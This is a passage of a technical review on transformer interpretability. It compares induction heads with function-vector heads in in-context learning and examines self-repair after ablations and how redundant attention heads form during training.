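| InternLM2 20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

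On the letter task, removing about ten heads causes most of Llama's drop in accuracy. On word pairs, removing the first ten heads lowers accuracy by only 3 points, and removing another twenty or so lowers it by 27 more. With five examples instead of ten, removing the first ten heads lowers accuracy by 11 points. The extra examples probably give the model a larger margin, which hides the effect of the first removals. But the heads may also be partly redundant, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

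InternLM2 loses little additional accuracy on these two tasks when the share of heads removed rises from 1% to 3%, and it stays well above chance. Some other part of the model must be supporting its answers. Its accuracy drops more when the word-pair task has four labels, from 77% to 68% and then to 41%.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples raised accuracy above the zero-shot level on ordinary classification tasks. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 64% of this gain on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 12% for random heads. On a sentiment test, it eliminated the entire gain, and the model did slightly worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection showed no such gap between induction heads and random heads.

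Crosbie and Shutova also tried to confirm that the induction behaviour itself was responsible. They left the heads in place but stopped them attending to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token, including the labels of earlier examples. In Llama, this usually reduced performance about as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2 it often reduced performance more, perhaps because a blocked head still attends to other tokens and adds misleading information, whereas a removed head's output is replaced by its average, which is constant. The result supports their view, but the test is not specific to induction, since a head that reads the labels to encode the task would lose its input too. They also point out that disabling one mechanism cannot show whether it is the only one.

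### Scoring heads for induction and for function vectors

Function-vector heads are part of a different account of in-context learning, in which the model compresses the examples into a vector that represents the task. Todd and colleagues proposed this account, as did Hendel, Geva and Globerson in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

To compare the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the open Pythia series, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they feed the model 50 random tokens r_1 … r_50 and then the same tokens again, written r′_1 … r′_50. The score of head a is

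S_I(a) = Σ_(i=1..50) a(r′_i → r_(i+1))

where a(r′_i → r_(i+1)) is the attention that the head gives to r_(i+1) while the model processes r′_i. This is the token that followed the same token the first time. They average over 1,000 sequences and divide by the head's total attention, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

For the function-vector score, they use the shuffled-answer test of Todd and colleagues. They restore the head's usual output for the task on a shuffled prompt with ten examples and measure how much this helps:

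S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā_t is the head's average output on correct prompts for task t, and f(…)[y] is the probability of the correct answer y. If that probability is 0.02 on the shuffled prompt and 0.10 after the replacement, the head scores 0.08. The final score averages over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

The induction score measures where a head attends in random text, while the function-vector score measures how much the head helps on few-shot tasks. This gives the function-vector ranking an advantage in any experiment that tests few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduce the problem by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and evaluating the ablations on 19 others. However, 11 of the 19 come from the same collection as the 26, and four more are variations on tasks in that collection.

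The scoring method also affects which heads count as function-vector heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by the size of their output on a task, with and without subtracting a baseline. The two rankings shared only five or six of their top ten heads, and on a task about capitals, vectors from the heads chosen without the subtraction did not work at all. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they are to the labels in the examples, and finds that some of them work against the correct answer. Removing these heads together with the helpful ones would understate how much the helpful ones contribute. Yin and Steinhardt's score should mostly avoid this problem because it ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the correct answer.

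Induction heads and function-vector heads are largely distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score therefore also removes many function-vector heads.

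### Sparing one kind of head while removing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this overlap. They mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking and measured few-shot accuracy. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The curves for the two kinds of head converged as more heads were removed, which one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

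They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and continued down the ranking. In a model with 1,024 heads, this protects about 20. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise protected the top 2% by induction score.

With the function-vector heads protected, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of random heads. Removing function-vector heads while protecting induction heads still reduced accuracy greatly. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the earlier drop in accuracy came mostly from removing heads that perform both functions, and that function-vector heads matter most for few-shot learning. Their ablation results also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the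 output of another random head.

The comparison with random heads may slightly overstate the support for this conclusion. If the random sample can include function-vector heads, removing 20% of all heads at random will on average remove a fifth of the top function-vector heads, while the induction ablation removes none. Equal damage from the two ablations would then mean that induction heads contribute somewhat more than an ordinary head, though still far less than function-vector heads.

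Kapl and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on three models with the computational depth of a 3-billion-parameter network. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew deeper during training by duplicating layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, with the same kind of exclusion, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. However, removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model depends on induction heads.

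### The token-loss difference reverses the ranking

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite pattern for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, again with exclusion. Kapl and colleagues found the same in all three of their models. So Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads drive the measure they used, even if few-shot accuracy depends mainly on other heads.

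Kapl and colleagues also show why the measures diverge. They removed 9% of the heads and tracked the increase in loss at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised loss more at early positions than removing induction heads did. That effect soon leveled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position.

The token-loss difference can miss heads that are useful throughout a text. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 at both positions, the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads instead adds 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.25, even though the model predicts both tokens better than it does without function-vector heads. Something similar happened in the ordinary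 model of Kapl and colleagues, where removing function-vector heads was still more harmful than removing induction heads even late in the text.

Model size explains another part of the dispute. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. As models grew, the difference between these effects widened, and the advantage of induction heads on the token-loss difference shrank. Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on models with up to six layers, so extending their conclusion to large models was a guess, as they acknowledged.

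But Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so neither the measure nor model size explains their results. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the results to overlap between the two kinds of head. This is possible, since Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function-vector scores. Yet removing ten induction heads cut accuracy on the letter task by more than 30 points, and if Llama 3 resembles the models for which function-vector scores have been computed, very few of those ten would be top function-vector heads.

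The choice of tasks may matter more. In the letter and word-pair tasks, the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt, so a head can solve them by finding a similar example and copying its label. When the task is to give a word's opposite, the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy. Most of the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used come from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes many like this. Induction heads could be essential for some tasks and irrelevant to others, and an average over 19 tasks would hide this. Running the exclusion experiment on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would be a good way to test this.

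### Backup or separate mechanism

Induction heads and function-vector heads are not fully redundant on the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt tested, because removing only the function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy. If the two kinds were fully redundant, removing only one would have no effect.

Function-vector heads might still act as a one-way backup, contributing to these tasks themselves and also compensating for induction heads when those are removed. Alternatively, the induction heads may never have contributed to these tasks. In both cases, accuracy would change little as long as the function-vector heads remained, so the exclusion experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

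Recording the function-vector heads' output before and after removing the induction heads would show whether the function-vector heads compensate for the loss. If their output stayed the same, the next step would be to remove both kinds of head and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each kind alone. If removing both did much more damage than that sum, it would suggest that the two kinds overlap in function. Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, without exclusion, often removed both kinds together, but it does not allow this comparison because it fixed the number of removed heads and varied only the mixture.

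They also scored the heads of all seven Pythia models at eight points in training, and the scores show that the two kinds of head are at least related. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many eventual function-vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head moved in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time that induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. This suggests that induction contributes to few-shot learning early in training, even if it matters little in a large trained model.

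Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction helps some heads learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, after which they stop performing induction. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Training runs that suppress induction heads could test this conjecture more directly. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other function, and that their induction scores fall because they divide their attention among several functions. This does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. We cannot tell from either conjecture whether a former induction head could perform induction again after an ablation, because the scores were measured only on the intact model.

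*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests more directly whether a function vector can do the work of induction-like heads, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. In this model, symbolic induction heads predict the next abstract symbol, and retrieval heads find the token it stands for. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB.

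Removing the seven symbolic induction heads then left accuracy at 89% on ABB but reduced it to 65% on ABA. The vector could therefore replace these heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. It could not replace the nine retrieval heads, whose removal cut accuracy to 13% on ABB and 29% on ABA. This is good evidence that a function vector can replace some induction-like heads. But the vector was added artificially, at 25 times its normal strength, so the result does not show that a model would make the same substitution on its own when its induction heads fail. Symbolic induction heads also differ from the heads that copy repeated tokens.

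Backup could also come from heads that do not rank highly as induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights to divide its heads into groups that communicate closely, then removes the group with the most induction heads. It measures how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time the block appears. Removing the whole group eliminated virtually all of this gain, while removing only the five recognised induction heads eliminated 60.8%. Removing the group's other heads one at a time had almost no effect.

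The paper calls these other members redundant, but they might instead make many small contributions that add up, or supply the recognised heads with information. In any of these cases, removing a few top-scoring induction heads leaves a model with some capacity for induction. This limitation affects Yin and Steinhardt's results, which come from removing up to 20% of the heads, less than Crosbie and Shutova's, which come from removing at most 3%.

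### Heads that guide induction heads

Some heads matter because they help other heads attend to the right position. Suppose a model reads a long sequence built from the blocks a b c, b c a and c b a in random order. In the second block, c is followed by a, and in the third, it is followed by b. A simple induction head that reaches c will find both continuations but cannot select the right one to copy. The same problem arises in a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, where the right continuation of "San" depends on the context.

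Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied such sequences in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Over the course of the prompt, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the continuation from the right kind of block. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, though still above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

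To find the source of the contextual information, Saanum and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell from a head's output whether the current block was of the same type as the previous one. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, which they call context-matching heads. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, so they also removed one such head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and observed the effect on an induction head in the next layer.

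The removed head always attended to the token immediately before the current one. Without it, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right context. On the standard account of induction, the removed head simply supplies the identity of the token before each position, so removing it should stop the induction head from finding earlier continuations. Presumably other heads also supply this identity, which would make the removed head redundant for finding earlier continuations but necessary for selecting those from the right context.

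The ablations in the dispute over induction heads could easily miss a head like this. It attends to the previous token rather than to an earlier continuation, so it should have a low induction score, and researchers who remove the heads with the highest scores would leave it in place. Even if Olsson and colleagues removed it, their method would miss its effect because they held the attention patterns of all later heads fixed.

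## Self-repair after an ablation, and how far it reaches in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt did not compare what the remaining heads contribute before and after others are removed. Other researchers often have, but mostly on prompts whose answer is a name or a fact. Their work shows that self-repair occurs but is usually partial, and that some of it is a by-product of the ablation. There is much less evidence that self-repair protects few-shot learning.

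### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define the quantity as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE_head is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If nothing later in the model responded, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE_head is −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model restored 0.3 of the 0.5.

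The result can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.8 in the same example, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda interpret this as breakage, in which later components perform worse because they relied on the head. Repair and breakage can happen together, and the formula gives only their sum. A head whose removal causes 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of breakage would appear to have no effect on later components.

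### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

The first clear case of self-repair was in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues saw other heads take over after the name movers, the heads that copy the right name, were ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three main name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which suggests that at least some of these heads can stand in for others.

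Gong and colleagues also removed the main name movers while freezing the heads their search had identified as backups at their intact-model outputs. The margin then fell sharply. This is good evidence of self-repair, because it shows that a change in those heads had preserved the answer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

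In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect. Their model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may encourage self-repair in models trained with it.

To measure the effect over the whole dataset, they added up the changes in all later layers and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct effect. Beyond layer 13 of 32, the slope was always less than one, so the model did not fully recover. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. This figure does not extend to the whole model, because early layers have almost no direct effect to restore and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

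Much of the response came from late feed-forward layers rather than from other heads taking over. These layers often lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. At layer 23, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in the response, more than at any other layer, and almost all of that response came from feed-forward layers lowering the logit less. So the layer where compensation was most predictable provides little evidence of backup heads.

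### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time, a less drastic intervention than ablating a whole layer, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They used up to a million tokens of general text, a broader test than factual prompts. They averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens.

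Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but removing them still lowered the correct token's logit. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model restored almost nothing, and sometimes it restored more than the head had contributed, so the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted how much the logit fell. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by assuming the model repairs a fixed share of the damage.

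Ablating heads even in the last layer of Pythia 1B led to some self-repair. This is surprising because Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and feed-forward block in parallel, so the final normalisation is the only later step that can compensate for the lost heads.

### How the loss shrinks

Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If S is this factor in the intact model and S′ is the factor after the ablation, a head in the last layer of such a model obeys

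Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE_head

A useful head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S, and dividing by S′ leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of this, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The formula for self-repair gives 0.29, although no other component has changed its output.

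Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over the tokens where the head matters most. They warn that this figure is rough. Individual ratios were so extreme that they clipped each one to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and normalisation often restored more than the head's entire direct effect. They also say normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

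Normalisation matters much less for the margin than for a single logit. In the example above, if a rival token has a logit of 13 that the head does not affect, the ablation reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53. This is a fall of 0.47, almost the full 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number also leaves their order unchanged. Final normalisation therefore explains little about few-shot experiments that measure margins or count right answers, although changes in normalisation inside the model might still affect them.

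A second mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a combined contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda call this mechanism anti-erasure.

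They found that a few neurons often account for a large part of this response. In Llama 7B, they ablated one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward layer. In over 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so a few neurons do not fully explain the response.

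Attention heads can behave in a similar way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating a word. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and reduces its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's behavior on ordinary text.

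In the name task, the same behaviour works against the right answer, because the right name is also a repeated word. Removing the name movers leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, so they reduce the margin less. To measure how much this contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after the ablation. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total increase across all later heads. This figure comes from one task in one small model, though the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

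The backup heads work differently. They contribute little in the intact model and begin to copy the right name after the ablation. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and suppressing heads attend to it more. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the part of the name movers' output that raises the name's logit. When they removed only that part from the signal reaching the backup heads, most of those heads hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output must limit their copying in the intact model, and the researchers did not identify it.

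Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Each layer may reduce whatever error remains in the prediction encoded in the current residual stream. If several heads can copy names, the first one to do so may also leave a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name.

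There is some evidence for this hypothesis, but it probably describes only some heads. In the intact model, the backup heads sometimes copy names on more general text. They also start copying in the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect shrinks as they add more of its own output to its input. But other heads have a larger effect when they receive their own output, and many tasks depend on a sequence of different heads that later layers could not easily repeat.

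### Real backup and side effects

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. Training does not specifically prepare the model for such a state, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an accidental response to it. Self-repair through normalisation is the clearest example. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally damage parts of a model and so favour models that still work despite the damage, but they did not test this.

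Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream the most. For one Pythia 160M head, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation reduced the scaling factor every time, while resample ablation reduced it about 91% of the time. Researchers can also freeze the normalisation factor at its original value, or use path patching, which changes what a head sends to a chosen destination while leaving its other connections intact. These methods reduce side effects, but the more of the model a researcher freezes, the less the experiment shows about whether the model could work without the head.

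In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like self-repair is usually a response that was already present. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, without giving examples. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, instead of simply removing the neurons. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between.

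They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer. They found that the contribution roughly follows

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant for the unit and γ is the strength of its response to the signal. A backup that switches on only after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal becomes weak enough, and then jump. A straight line means that the unit responds by the same amount to every small change, including changes near the intact state. If γ is negative, the unit pushes against the signal, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition.

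Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

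These results are strong evidence against the idea that an ablation activates otherwise inactive components, at least in this task. They do not rule out backup in a practical sense. A unit with a negative slope can oppose the right answer in the intact model and support it once the signal is weak enough. One neuron in Qwen went from −5.7 to +8.7 nats as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Removing a component that supports the answer after an ablation will do further damage, even if its contribution changed gradually.

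Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ elsewhere in the models. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps partly because Ahmad and colleagues measured differences between answer tokens, which rescaling affects less than it affects single logits.

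In some models, layers also substantially oppose each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, and some pairs of layers reached −0.4. Unrelated random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

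Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each layer was responding to the previous one by changing the strength of a layer's output before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed the output, the next layer tended to write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that removing the output puts the model in an abnormal state and that the response may be unrelated to the usual correction. The similarity measure also captures only the direction of the response, not how much of the lost information returned.

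GPT-2 does not show this opposition between neighbouring layers, yet researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small. Correction between layers therefore cannot explain self-repair in general, though it may contribute in other models. Patrawala and colleagues used ordinary text, so their results do not show whether this correction affects few-shot learning.

### Does self-repair protect few-shot learning?

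The best measurements of self-repair come from tests on names, facts, true-or-false questions and general text, and the same percentages may not apply when a model learns a task from examples. Rushing and Nanda say that induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed into them do not seem to be repaired, though they describe this as anecdotal and give no measurements. They suggest that the model may need these heads so often that it always relies on their output.

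Crosbie and Shutova's results are compatible with this, since removing about ten induction heads from Llama 3 8B greatly reduced its accuracy on the letter task. But a large loss does not rule out partial repair, because the loss might have been larger without it.

Function-vector heads encode the task, and later components use that information to produce the answer, so much of these heads' effect may be indirect. Suppose that one of them has a direct effect of 0.1, but that losing its task information would lower the right answer's logit by 2.0 in total without repair. If other heads replace half of the missing information, the logit falls by 1.0. The self-repair formula gives −1.0 − (−0.1) = −0.9, which looks like breakage, even though the model has recovered half of its loss. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers only the repair of direct effects. A better test for function-vector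 heads would measure whether later heads restore the task information.

An informal forum post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes an experiment closer to this. The prompts contain number pairs such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), in which the second is twice the first plus three. The experiment copies the residual stream from a run of Llama 3 8B with these examples into a run without them, to find the first layer at which the copy transfers some version of the task. In the intact model, this is layer 12.

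Removing all the attention heads in layers 10 and 11 did not change the model's answer much, but the first successful transfer moved to layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. Removing the heads in layer 13 moved the first successful transfer again, to layer 16, and heads in layer 15 became more active. We would expect this pattern if later heads can work out the task when earlier ones have not.

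Still, this is weak evidence. The post omits accuracy figures and the number of prompts used. It also includes no results for holding the later heads at their original outputs, so their increased activity may not be what saved the answer. These heads may also have already been working out the task in the intact model, with the transfer test detecting the earlier heads first. The experiment is a good reason to look for self-repair in few-shot learning, but it does not show how common or strong self-repair is there.

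Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They trained the models only on correct sequences, then tested them on prompts with some of the numbers corrupted. A ten-layer model still answered half of the prompts correctly when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. When they removed four, six or all eight heads in a single layer, accuracy on the corrupted prompts stayed about the same, on average over the layers tested.

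Garg and Beck distinguish this kind of recovery from repair after an ablation, because the damage is in the input and the model's components are intact. A number sequence contains many examples of the same rule, so a model can lose several and still infer it. Their patching experiments support this explanation. In the first layer, restoring activations at a corrupted number's position affected the answer about 20 times as much as restoring them at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect.

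The result for removed heads is harder to interpret. No single layer's heads appear essential on average, but one layer could still matter because this is an average over layers. The other layers may have contributed all along or changed their output after the ablation, and Garg and Beck did not measure which. Their experiment shows that prompts can contain redundant information, which could make a few-shot task robust even if no head backs up another.

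### Can partial repair hide an important head?

Circuit researchers can reasonably reply to concerns about self-repair that they usually want to know which heads belong in a circuit and do not need to measure each head's effect exactly. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest. If one head contributes 3.0 to the right answer and most others contribute 0.05, repairing 70% of the first head's loss still leaves an effect of 0.9, so an ablation would easily identify that head.

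This reply is weaker when heads have similar effects. Suppose one head contributes 0.20 and another 0.10. If the model repairs 70% of the first loss and none of the second, their measured effects are 0.06 and 0.10, which reverses their ranking. Rushing and Nanda accept that uneven repair can cause such errors for borderline components. They also note that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on some narrow sets of prompts.

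Few-shot tasks could be vulnerable to both problems. Their prompts are narrow and repetitive, and in the models that Gao and Gao examined, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats. Small differences in repair could therefore affect which heads a researcher includes. Even the most important heads can be hard to detect by removing them. In the name task, the three main name movers do much of the copying in the intact model, yet Gong and colleagues found that removing all three reduced the margin by only about 11%.

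## Training experiments on how redundant heads form

Most of the experiments so far damaged models that had finished training. They could show that a model tolerates the loss of some heads, but not why it had more heads than it needed. Researchers who train their own models can watch redundant heads form, and can vary the training to see what makes them more likely to form.

### A model with no spare parts

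In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt lists four pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply that pair's second token. Most tokens get new embeddings in every batch, so the model cannot memorise the pairs and has to look up the answer in the prompt.

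The researchers describe the model's weights in terms of 28 directions, each corresponding to a simple operation. Only four grew much during training. Three of these make up an induction circuit: α makes the first head attend to the previous token, β makes the second head attend to the position after an earlier copy of the query, and γ turns what the second head retrieves into an answer. The fourth stores memorised pairs. The researchers then deleted all but a few chosen directions and tested the model on pairs it could not have memorised.

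| Directions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything (intact model) | 0.77 |
| α, β and γ | 0.75 |
| α and β | 0.00 |
| α and γ | 0.05 |
| β and γ | 0.03 |

Ablation shows that the three directions suffice here and that the model fails if any one of them is removed. But the design guarantees much of this result, because a model with one head per layer has no second head that could do the same job.

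An induction circuit uses heads in two different layers, so a three-layer version with one head per layer could build one in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Training usually produced one of these circuits, and the starting weights determined which. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both of the others because it uses the same heads for different jobs. The other two share their previous-token head and can cooperate, and there is no sharp boundary between the starting weights that favour one and those that favour the other. Extra layers therefore don't guarantee redundant circuits, but circuits that share a component can apparently develop together.

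Musat and colleagues also prove, for an idealised version of the two-layer model, that one mechanism can slow the growth of another. Once the model has memorised the common pairs, the training signal for the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

where f_r is the share of queries with rare tokens and f_v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the memorised one. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the induction circuit gets 28% of its original signal, because the model already answers the other 72% of queries correctly. One might expect a first induction head to hold back a second in the same way, so that redundant heads would be rare.

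### Several induction heads where one is enough

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that several induction heads can form anyway. Their transformer also has two layers and no feed-forward layers, but has eight heads in each layer. Each prompt shows images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then an image of one of the two characters again. The model has to give the matching label. Labels are random in every prompt, so it has to use the examples.

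Early in training, the model learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer showed some induction behaviour, but Head 3 formed first and became the strongest.

Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head in the second layer had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then tested each second-layer head alone by switching off the others. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, about the same as the other seven heads together. Some of the weaker heads also did well alone, although removing them one at a time had made them look useless.

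The other second-layer heads must already have been supplying enough evidence for the right label. Self-repair by later heads cannot explain this result, because the second layer is the last one and its heads work in parallel, so removing one cannot change what the others write.

Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, which is compatible with both distributed computation and redundancy. Additive heads can be redundant if their combined contribution is larger than the task requires. Suppose Head 3 adds 4 to the margin between the right and the wrong label, and four weaker heads add 1 each. The full margin is 8, and it is 4 with either Head 3 alone or the four weaker heads alone. The model answers correctly in all three cases, so either Head 3 or the weaker group is sufficient.

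The same example suggests why training would build more than the task needs. With two possible labels, the loss is about 0.018 nats at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Training minimises the loss, so it continues to reward heads that widen the margin after accuracy has stopped improving. This reward becomes very small, but the training objective does not penalise a head for duplicating another head's work. The model was trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy, so dropout did not cause the redundancy here.

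### Fixing activations during training

Activation patching normally changes a finished model. Singh and colleagues built software that can also hold chosen activations at fixed values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. This method, which they call clamping, lets researchers see how one part learns when another is absent from the start or already works perfectly.

They first trained the model with only one active head in the second layer, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version eventually matched the full model's near-perfect performance, though more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't needed to solve the task.

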